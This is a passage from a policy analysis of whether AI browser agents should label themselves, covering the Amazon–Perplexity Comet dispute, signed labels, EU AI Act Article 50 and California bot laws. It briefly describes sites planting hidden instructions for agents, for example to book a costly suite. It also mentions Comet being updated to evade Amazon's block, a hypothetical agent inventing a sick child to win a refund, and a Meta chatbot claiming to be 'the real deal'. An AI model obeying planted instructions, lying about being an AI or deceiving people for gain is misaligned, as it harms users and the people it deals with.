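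Both briefs concern who can be punished under hacking law and don't argue against labels, but their examples create a problem for a rule that every automated visitor must identify itself. EFF describes how ProPublica journalists used a program that posed as an Amazon customer without a Prime subscription and found that Amazon was hiding the best deals from many shoppers. If the program had announced itself, Amazon could have shown it different results. A labelling rule would need an exception for this sort of test.

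The two sides agree on more than one might expect from the lawsuit. The News/Media Alliance defends journalists' right to collect information from public web pages, including with automated tools, and accepts that companies and officials have sometimes applied hacking laws too broadly. It asked the court to require accurate identification only where a site both controls access, such as with a login page or paywall, and has expressly demanded such identification.

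### Is the agent a tool or a visitor?

Amazon's comparison with travel agencies works best when the agent's provider is a separate party to the purchase. Perplexity's earlier service fits because it bought from Amazon through accounts that Perplexity managed. An assistant working in the customer's own account is more like a secretary who books a flight on an airline's website with the boss's login, and airlines don't normally ask who entered the booking.

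The comparison with a secretary has limits too. A secretary works for one boss, while a provider's model may make choices for millions of customers and repeat the same mistake in many accounts. The provider may also have its own interests. If it earned a commission from certain shops, for example, the claim that the agent works only for the user would be much less convincing.

The ACLU argues that a service acting at a user's request and with their consent "stands in the user's shoes". The appeal court took a similar view of who accesses Amazon. Who is accessing the site matters a lot in hacking law, but it doesn't settle whether the tool should identify itself. Browsers are also the user's tools, and they have always sent websites a name.

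Whether the agent is a tool matters more to whether a site may refuse it. If the agent is a separate business, the aquarium can decline to deal with it and still serve the parent. If the agent is the parent's tool, banning it restricts how the parent may use their own account. That restriction might be justified when the agent causes damage, but the aquarium's preference for customers who see its ads is not a good enough reason.

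The News/Media Alliance goes much further in the site's favour, arguing that a user may give an agent access only if the site has reached an agreement with the agent's provider. A large provider could perhaps negotiate with Amazon and the biggest newspapers, but not with every smaller site. A new provider would find it even harder, so this rule would favour providers that are already large.

### Do sites treat labelled agents fairly?

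Blocking is the clearest evidence that websites treat agents differently. Amazon tried to keep out Comet and later blocked Meta's Muse, and OpenAI warns that some sites refuse its cloud browser, which signs its requests. Neither Comet nor Muse identified itself, so Amazon's actions don't show how it would treat an agent that did. But Kaba told Perplexity to identify Comet and to respect Amazon's decisions about agents, so identifying Comet would not have guaranteed it access.

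Browser makers have had this problem for decades. Educated Guesswork explains that sites often switch off features for browsers whose names they don't recognise, so new browsers imitate established ones. Chrome's own user-agent string still contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari", so Comet's use of Chrome's string is less unusual than Amazon's complaint suggests. Using that string hides the agent from Amazon, but it also keeps sites from giving a new browser a worse page.

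There is less evidence about prices. For *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014) tested 16 shopping and travel sites and found personalised prices or search results on nine. Travelocity, for example, changed some hotel prices for people using Apple mobile devices. The study is old and didn't involve AI agents, but it shows that sites have used information about a visitor's software to set prices. A fair test today would compare the offers that labelled and unlabelled agents get from the same shops at the same time.

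Sites can also change what an agent sees. In *A Whole New World* (2025), Shaked Zychlinski showed that a malicious site could recognise agents by their browser fingerprints and serve them a hidden version of a page containing planted instructions. If agents were labelled, the attacker wouldn't need to fingerprint them. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a hotel that plants an instruction to book a large suite when the user has asked for the cheapest room. With a label, the hotel could show this page only to agents and show an ordinary one to people, who might complain if they saw the instruction.

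Not every site would use labels against agents. PPC Land cites research from September 2025 that found major British and American retailers were keen to work with agents, though Amazon was the main exception. The research firm EMARKETER notes that Walmart and Etsy have direct relationships with platforms such as ChatGPT. These retailers might offer labelled agents a faster checkout to win customers from Amazon.

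Amazon may also become more open to outside agents. Retail Dive quotes an Amazon executive who expected the company to find ways to work with them but complained that they often get prices and delivery estimates wrong. A label would let Amazon identify which agent was making these mistakes and offer it more reliable data, though the label alone wouldn't correct them.

### Who bears the cost of a voluntary label?

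If labels are voluntary, providers that use them are at a disadvantage because their agents can be recognised, while other providers can continue as before. A site that blocks labelled agents would lose the customers of honest providers and still serve unlabelled agents that look like Chrome.

A label is worth having if it saves customers more time than it adds. As a rough example, suppose a provider's customers give it 100 shopping tasks. At 30 of the sites, labelled agents skip a security check, which saves a minute each time. Another five sites refuse labelled agents, and the customer spends ten minutes doing each of those tasks by hand. The label saves 30 minutes but adds 50, so the customers would be better off without it. If only two sites refused, the label would add 20 minutes and be worthwhile.

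In general, a label saves customers time if

w × g > b × c

Here w is the share of tasks on sites that reward labels, g is the time saved on each of those tasks, b is the share of tasks on sites that block labelled agents, and c is the time lost on each of those. The example uses invented numbers, but it shows why a few sites that block labelled agents can discourage a provider from labelling its agent anywhere. A provider could avoid this by labelling its agent only on sites that welcome it, though the sites that block labelled agents would then not be told when an agent is acting.

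Several of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested sent generic user-agent strings, as Comet did. Amazon's claim that Comet is an exception, because other browsers with agents use distinctive strings, is therefore not generally true. Perplexity was following a common practice, although it went further when it updated Comet to get past Amazon's barrier.

A compulsory label would spread the burden more evenly among established companies, which have reputations to protect and can be sued. It wouldn't affect a criminal who runs a bot to test stolen passwords. This weakens the security argument for labels but doesn't defeat it, because if most legitimate agents identified themselves, a site would have fewer unexplained visits to investigate and less reason to challenge a customer whose typing looks unusual.

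The News/Media Alliance's proposal would have required agents to label themselves only where a site asked. An agent that ignored the request would have lost its authorisation under hacking law. That is a severe penalty for leaving out a name, particularly if the site wants the name to block the agent. An ordinary consumer or competition rule could require a label without making its absence part of a hacking offence.

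### What does a label reveal about the person?

A label that describes the software can also reveal something about the person using it. Web designers have already had this debate about screen readers, which read pages aloud, mainly for blind people. A site that could detect a screen reader might offer a better page, but it could also infer that the visitor is disabled and turn them away, exploit them or share that information.

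The World Wide Web Consortium's *Web Platform Design Principles* say that, to protect privacy, new web features should not let sites detect assistive technology without the user's consent, even when the features are meant to help. An early version of the Accessibility Object Model, a proposed way for pages to work better with assistive technology, broke this rule because it included events that occurred only when someone was using such technology. Those events could have revealed the user's disability to the site, so the designers replaced them with events that look like ordinary keyboard input.

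Many screen-reader users are more comfortable with detection than the principles would suggest. In a 2014 survey by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, more than three quarters of respondents said they were at least somewhat comfortable with it, and the share was higher if detection led to better accessibility. These answers support giving each person a choice, but they don't justify exposing the minority who objected.

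Browser agents are only partly comparable to screen readers. A screen reader conveys a page to its user, who still decides what to buy, but an agent may choose the product and complete the purchase while the user is away, so a site has more reason to want to know about it. The label "AI agent" alone also reveals less about the user than detecting a screen reader does, because people use agents for many reasons.

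But some disabled people use agents because clicking and typing are difficult. For them, a ban on agents could have much the same effect as a ban on assistive technology. EFF warned that Amazon's reading of hacking law could let sites forbid screen readers and password managers, since these also change how a person uses a page. A site that refuses agents should therefore at least give people who can't easily use a mouse another way to buy.

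More specific labels reveal more about the user. According to PPC Land, Comet was at first available only to customers who paid $200 a month. A shop that saw the name "Comet" then would have known that the visitor could probably afford expensive software, and might have shown them costlier products. A label for an agent designed for people with tremors would reveal much more sensitive information, about the user's health.

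When a parent logs in to buy aquarium tickets, the aquarium already knows their name, and a label identifying the agent's provider would add one more fact to their record. If the parent were only reading the opening hours, the same label could help the site recognise them without a login, especially if few visitors used that agent. This is a reason to require labels for purchases before requiring them for reading.

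### Positions between secrecy and a full identity check

One compromise is to identify the agent without identifying its user. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own ID. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up information about it, including its safety certifications and whom to contact if it malfunctions. The paper compares this to aircraft IDs, which can identify a particular Boeing 747 and lead to information about others of the same type.

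An ID for a single session would be more useful to the aquarium than the name of a provider. If an agent bought 40 tickets by mistake, the aquarium could give the session's ID to the provider, which could find the right record without learning about the member's other visits. A new ID for each session would also make it harder for sites to follow a person around the web. The provider could still connect the sessions, so privacy would depend on how long the provider keeps its records and who can demand them.

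Web Bot Auth is simpler because its signatures identify the provider, not the user or the session. A site may therefore punish everyone who uses the service for one person's behaviour.

Another compromise is to require a label only for some actions. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified where an AI system could have a large effect, such as when it makes a financial transaction or contacts a person. Amazon's public statement also concerns apps that offer to make purchases, although its letter to Perplexity covers everything Comet does in the store. Under a rule limited to purchases and posts, the parent's agent could compare ticket prices without a label but would identify itself at the checkout or in the support chat.

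Disclosing an agent only at the point of purchase would protect comparison shopping, because a shop couldn't use the label to hide its prices from agents that were still looking. It wouldn't solve the advertising problem, since agents load most pages before the purchase. At the end of each month, a provider could instead tell each site how many pages its agents had loaded there. The site could then correct its advertising bills without knowing which visits were automated, but it would have to trust the provider's count.

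In the most balanced compromise, agents would label themselves and sites would have a duty not to discriminate against those that do. This would give Amazon the openness it asks for and Perplexity's customers the equal treatment Perplexity says they deserve. Neither company proposed this in the statements described here, but European banks already work under a similar rule.

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, lets people use other companies' apps to view their bank accounts or make payments. The app must identify itself to the bank. In return, the bank must not discriminate against the app's requests without objective reasons, though it can refuse access if it has evidence of fraud or unauthorised use.

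The banking example also shows that a company can formally comply with such a duty and still obstruct an intermediary. In 2020, the European Banking Authority published an opinion on obstacles that banks were creating for these apps, such as unnecessary security checks. Shops could similarly obstruct agents with slow pages or repeated CAPTCHAs. Payment apps also need approval from a regulator, so a similar rule for shopping agents would need some way to decide which agents qualify.

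### The aquarium tickets under four rules

The effect of each rule is easier to see in a single purchase. The parent asks an agent to buy four tickets through their aquarium account while they do something else. A nearby restaurant advertises on the ticket page and pays the aquarium two cents each time a visitor sees the ad. (The price is invented.)

| Rule | Parent | Aquarium | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
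| No label | Keeps the usual access and price, unless the site detects the agent | Can't easily separate agents from people | Pays for ads that nobody sees |
| Unsigned label | May get help or be refused | Can count honest agents but can't safely give them privileges | Stops paying for labelled visits |
| Signed label | May get faster service or be refused, and reveals the agent's provider | Can reward, limit or block a particular agent | Same as with an unsigned label |
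| Signed label with a duty not to discriminate | Keeps access and price, but still reveals the provider | Can manage risks but not refuse agents as a group | Same again, but more agents may label themselves |

If the agent isn't labeled, the parent avoids being blocked for using one. But if it picks the wrong Saturday, the aquarium will probably assume the parent made the mistake. The restaurant pays two cents for an ad the parent never saw. At 1,000 agent visits a month, it would pay $20, too little to justify a lawsuit. The same error would matter much more to a company with Amazon's advertising business.

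An unsigned label removes that $20 from the bill, at least for agents that identify themselves accurately. The aquarium could also use the label to show the agent a plain page with dates and prices. But it couldn't let labelled agents skip a CAPTCHA or buy more tickets than usual, because a tout could copy the label. Touts would have no reason to copy a label that only brought restrictions, but the operators of honest agents would have no reason to keep using it either.

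A signature makes it safer for a website to give an agent privileges. The aquarium could let a trusted agent through quickly, hold its orders if researchers found a flaw in it, and ask its provider about a strange purchase. The aquarium gains the most from this rule because it decides how to use the information. The parent gains only if the aquarium is willing to serve agents. An aquarium that wanted people to see its gift shop could refuse every signed agent, and the parent would have to buy the tickets by hand or switch to an agent that doesn't sign.

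The duty not to discriminate would take that last option away from the aquarium. It would have to sell the agent the same tickets at the same price, with the member's discount. It could still limit the number of tickets per customer, ask the parent to confirm the order by email if there was a genuine risk, or block an agent that had caused fraud. The restaurant would stop paying for visits by agents but would also lose its chance to reach the parent. The aquarium would lose some advertising income and might raise ticket prices slightly for everyone to make up for it.

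This rule gives the parent the best terms, but it is the hardest to enforce. A small aquarium might not know which security checks count as discrimination, so it would make sense to apply the rule first to the largest shops and platforms. Someone would also have to check that labelled agents got the same prices as other visitors. The obvious test is to send a second agent without a label and compare the results, but enforcers would need an exemption from the labelling rule to do this.

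## What does the law say people must be told?

Under the European Commission's reading of the EU's AI Act, an agent that chats with a support worker should now identify itself as an AI, and the agent's provider must make sure that it does. The EU's highest court could still disagree. California's much narrower law covers people who use a bot to mislead someone in connection with a sale or an election, so an ordinary customer's agent will rarely break it. Neither law requires the label that Amazon wants for website operators.

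### The EU's duty to inform people

Article 50(1) of the AI Act covers AI systems meant to deal directly with "natural persons", the legal term for humans as opposed to companies. Providers must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the Act as of 27 July 2026, and that year's amendments kept this duty.

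The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever the company is based. A parent who sends an agent to buy aquarium tickets doesn't have to notify anyone under Article 50(1).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out four conditions for the duty. The system must use AI, it must be meant to interact, the interaction must be direct, and the other party must be a human being. Interaction means a two-way exchange, though a single question and answer is enough. The interaction isn't direct if a person passes on the AI's words, as when a support worker uses an AI tool to help write replies. But a provider can't avoid the duty just because someone could have checked the message; a person must have properly reviewed and sent it.

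The Commission reads the exception for obvious cases narrowly. A provider has to consider the average member of the likely audience, who should have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot doesn't, because customers may think a person is answering. An AI agent writing from a customer's own account is even harder to recognise, since the support worker sees the customer's name.

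Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. In Article 50, the AI Omnibus amendments delayed only the separate duty in paragraph 2 to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Providers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December to comply with it. Breaking either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

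National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. That presumably includes the agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so a single office may decide how the rule applies to the best-known products.

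### How the duty applies to agents

The AI Act doesn't use the word "agent". According to Conventus Law, the Commission considered adding the concept through the Omnibus but addressed agents in its guidelines instead.

Under those guidelines, the duty covers an agent that can interact with people while it carries out a task, such as making a booking, handling correspondence or buying something. The agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Often the provider can't know in advance whether an agent will interact with anyone, as with a browser agent that can open any website. The provider must then design the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person, including an employee acting for a company.

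The guidelines aren't binding, and this part of them is open to challenge. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* points out that the Act covers systems "intended" to interact with people, whereas the guidelines cover agents "capable" of it. A provider might argue that it built its agent to buy tickets and that the conversation with a support worker was incidental. That would be hard to believe if the company advertised help with emails and customer service, but more convincing if it had instructed its agent to stay out of chat windows. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, also uses the "capable" wording in its advice to providers, so a company that prefers the narrower reading may have to defend it in court.

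The notice has to reach the person by the start of the first interaction. The Commission says it isn't enough to include a line in the terms and conditions, a mark that only software can read, or a vague word such as "assistant". The signature that ChatGPT's cloud browser attaches to its requests therefore doesn't satisfy the duty to the support worker, who never sees it. An opening line such as "I'm an AI agent writing for Maria Santos" probably would. The agent must also be honest about what it is if the worker later asks or seems confused.

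### California's test of intent

California's bot law has applied since July 2019. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* gives its text. It is illegal to use a bot to communicate or interact with someone in California online if the user

- intends to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity,
- does so in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, and
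- wants to encourage a purchase or sale, or influence a vote in an election.

A person who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. A hotel owner would break the law by having a bot pose as a guest and describe a wonderful stay that never happened. A parent whose agent asks an aquarium about pushchairs wouldn't, because the question is genuine and nobody has tried to deceive the aquarium about it.

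The definition of a bot also fits browser agents badly. The statute defines a bot as an automated online account in which a person is responsible for none, or almost none, of the actions or posts. That describes a fake social media profile much better than a membership account that the parent has used for years and lends to an agent for ten minutes. A court could consider only those ten minutes, but the statute refers to the account.

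California's law also differs from the EU's rule in who is responsible. It applies to the person "using" the bot, which would more naturally mean the customer than the provider. If the agent invents a sick child to get a refund, it misleads the support worker, but the customer may not have known what it wrote and so may not have intended to deceive anyone. The statute covers the intentions of people and companies, not of a model. Unless the provider meant its agent to lie, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

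The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have closed much of this gap. It would have required anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously to make sure the bot identified itself in its first message and answered truthfully if asked, whether or not the user meant to deceive. The bill also extended the definition of a bot from accounts to applications, which would have made it easier to cover a browser agent. The user would still have been responsible for disclosure, so a parent whose agent didn't identify itself could have faced a $1,000 penalty.

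The bill had little visible opposition. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) records a vote of 77 to 2 in the Assembly and support from Microsoft. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) warned that new lawsuits could impose significant costs on the courts, and the bill stalled in committee in August 2025.

California passed a related law in 2026, but it protects customers who talk to a business's chatbot rather than websites visited by a user's AI. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1609* (2026) concerns customer service chatbots and describes the older bot law as still in force. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), from 1 January 2027 businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must not present such a chatbot as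 human, and must disclose that it isn't if a reasonable customer could be mistaken. When a customer asks for a person, they must also make a good-faith effort to connect them to one within 15 minutes or let them book an appointment.

That law requires nothing of the customer's own agent. A parent could have an agent ask for a human and wait in the queue, and the worker who then joined the chat might not know they were talking to software.

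### An order form, a support chat and a forum post

The table applies both laws to three things an agent might do for the parent. "Inferred" means the answer comes from the wording of the law, without a ruling or official guidance on that situation.

| What the agent does | EU duty to inform people | California duty to disclose | Who would bear the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits an order form that no person reads | Absent | Absent for an honest order (inferred) | Nobody |
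| Chats with a support worker | Clear under the Commission's guidelines | Absent for an honest question, doubtful if the agent lies to get a discount (inferred) | Provider in the EU, customer in California |
| Posts in a forum without the user's review | Probable for a reply, doubtful for a post that expects no answer (both inferred) | Absent for an honest post, probable for a deceptive sales pitch (both inferred) | Provider in the EU, the person using the bot in California |

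The order form is the simplest case, because the European Commission says that AI systems without direct contact with people fall outside Article 50(1). The duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content doesn't apply to the click either, because the guidelines exclude browser actions and web requests that nobody is meant to see.

The answer is less certain if the form has a box for comments. An agent booking a restaurant might write "window table please, it's my mother's birthday", and a waiter will read it. The waiter can't reply through the form, so this probably isn't an interaction, but the guidelines don't cover this case. A cautious provider could have the agent add "sent by an AI agent" to the comment.

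California's law can apply to an automated checkout even if no employee sees the order. A California State Assembly analysis notes that the law's definition of a person includes companies, so the aquarium could count as the person deceived. But an order for four tickets with a valid card doesn't deceive anyone about its content.

In the support chat, the EU duty clearly applies if the agent writes and sends the messages by itself. If the parent takes over and types the question, there is no duty, because the worker is talking to a person. The case is harder when the agent asks for approval before sending a message, as Gemini is meant to do. If the parent reads the draft and then sends it, the parent is the one talking to the worker and no notice is necessary, but a parent can also tap "approve" without reviewing the draft at all. Whether the worker should get a notice would then depend on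 how carefully the parent read, which the provider can't see. It would be safer for the provider to identify the agent either way.

If the aquarium uses a chatbot to answer customers, the agent's messages may never reach a person. But the Commission says that an agent should tell its own user when it relies on another AI system's output. The agent should therefore tell the parent that the answer about pushchairs came from a chatbot, which is useful to know if the answer turns out to be wrong.

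It is least clear whether Article 50(1) applies to the forum post. The Commission lists AI bots on social networks among the systems that must identify themselves, and a reply to another member's question looks like a direct exchange. But a review that the agent posts and never returns to is closer to publishing than to conversation. If the user checks the post and publishes it themselves, as auto browse is designed to allow, Article 50(1) probably doesn't apply.

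Article 50(4) separately requires a business to label AI-written text it publishes on matters of public interest, such as health or politics, unless someone has reviewed the text and taken editorial responsibility for it. This could cover a company whose agent posts about a medicine's side effects. It wouldn't cover the parent, because the duty excludes purely personal use. The provider must still put a machine-readable mark on the agent's text, but other members won't notice it unless they check the post with a detection tool.

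The guidelines also conflict with how forums work, because an agent is supposed to disclose whom it is acting for, but many forum members use pseudonyms. Someone who asks an agent to post a question about an embarrassing illness is unlikely to want it to add their real name. It would make sense for their username to be enough, but the guidelines don't address this.

### What the supervising user is entitled to

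Under the same guidelines, an agent should identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when it requests authorisation or reports back. The Commission also thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary when people need to stay aware and in control of an agent's actions. This comes close to requiring control markers, but the guidelines don't specify a live view or a stop button.

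Article 14 of the AI Act is much more specific about human oversight. It requires providers to design a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly,
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias,
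- interpret its output correctly,
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output, and
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it safely to a halt.

These duties haven't started yet. Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines* reports that the Omnibus agreement moved the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems will rarely apply to an agent that buys tickets or books a restaurant. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses. The list includes selecting job applicants, grading students, assessing whether someone can get credit and examining asylum applications, but not ordinary shopping.

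Whether a use is on the list depends more on its purpose than on the technology. A recruiter who has a browser agent open a jobs site and rank the candidates is using AI for a listed purpose. If the agent's provider didn't intend it for recruitment, the recruiter's company may take on the provider's duties by using it that way. But an applicant's use of an agent to fill in the application form is probably not on the list, even though a mistake could lose them the job.

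Even where Article 14 applies, it may not do much about over-reliance. A provider could satisfy part of it by training staff about automation bias or displaying a warning. In the third Microsoft study, people became more confident in wrong answers when they had a clearer display, and nothing suggests that a warning would have corrected this. The Act doesn't specify what share of mistakes an overseer should catch. A stronger rule would require the provider to test whether overseers find errors planted in realistic tasks.

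### Should the other people on a site be told?

The case for telling other people that an AI is operating the browser is strongest when they might otherwise share something or make a concession. An agent that works from screenshots sends messages from a support worker or marketplace seller to the company that runs the model. The seller may give an address or phone number without knowing this. A notice at the start wouldn't let the seller control what happens to the conversation, but they could save those details for a phone call with the buyer.

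A notice also helps people decide how much to trust a message. Suppose the agent writes that the parent's son can't manage stairs, and the worker offers to open a staff entrance. If the agent misunderstood an old conversation, the worker has made an exception for no reason. A worker who knew an AI wrote the message could ask the parent to confirm it. The same check could also help the parent by stopping an agent from cancelling the wrong booking.

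Negotiating through an undisclosed agent may be unfair to sellers. An agent can bargain with forty sellers at once and walk away from any of them without awkwardness. A seller who believes that one interested person is waiting may hold the item or lower the price. If told that the buyer is using an agent, the seller can ask for a deposit first. Buyers could always contact several sellers, but agents make it much easier to waste sellers' time.

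People may stop reading these notices if they see them often, but that is a better argument against repeating a notice than against giving it once. The Commission warns about "banner blindness" and says that one prominent notice will usually be enough. Support workers who see the same sentence in most of their chats will probably pay it less attention, as users do with permission requests. But a short opening line doesn't interrupt them the way a cookie banner does, and they can go back to it if a message seems strange.

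Stigma is a more serious concern. Some people use an agent because they find typing difficult or struggle to express themselves in writing, and a worker who sees the notice might be impatient with them or refuse to continue. The guidelines exclude automated translation and transcription tools, so a customer who dictates messages doesn't have to disclose it, but that exclusion doesn't cover someone whose agent composes the messages, even if they need the help just as much. Another California law, which requires hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio, exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029, according to the National Law Review.

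A similar exemption for agents would be difficult to apply, because disabled people often use the same products as everyone else. Customers would also have to prove a disability to claim the exemption. It would be better to leave the reason for using an agent out of the notice and require businesses to serve customers who use agents. "I'm an AI agent writing for Maria Santos" doesn't reveal why Maria uses one, and readers will be able to infer less about her reasons as more people use agents.

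The last objection is that a notice often makes no difference. The aquarium's pushchair policy is the same whoever asks. This is a good reason not to make a parent pay $1,000 for a missing notice, but a weaker reason to excuse the provider, which can add the notice automatically and can't tell beforehand which conversations will turn from pushchairs to refunds.

For a forum post or a quick question, a less demanding rule would be that an agent must never deny being an AI. This only helps people who are suspicious enough to ask, so it isn't sufficient for a negotiation or a complaint. The rule is still necessary where there is a label, because an agent can contradict its label. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes *WIRED*'s tests of Meta chatbots modelled on celebrities, which had "AI by Meta" written under their pictures. When *WIRED* asked a chatbot based on the chef Roy Choi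 whether it was an AI, it replied that it was "the real deal".
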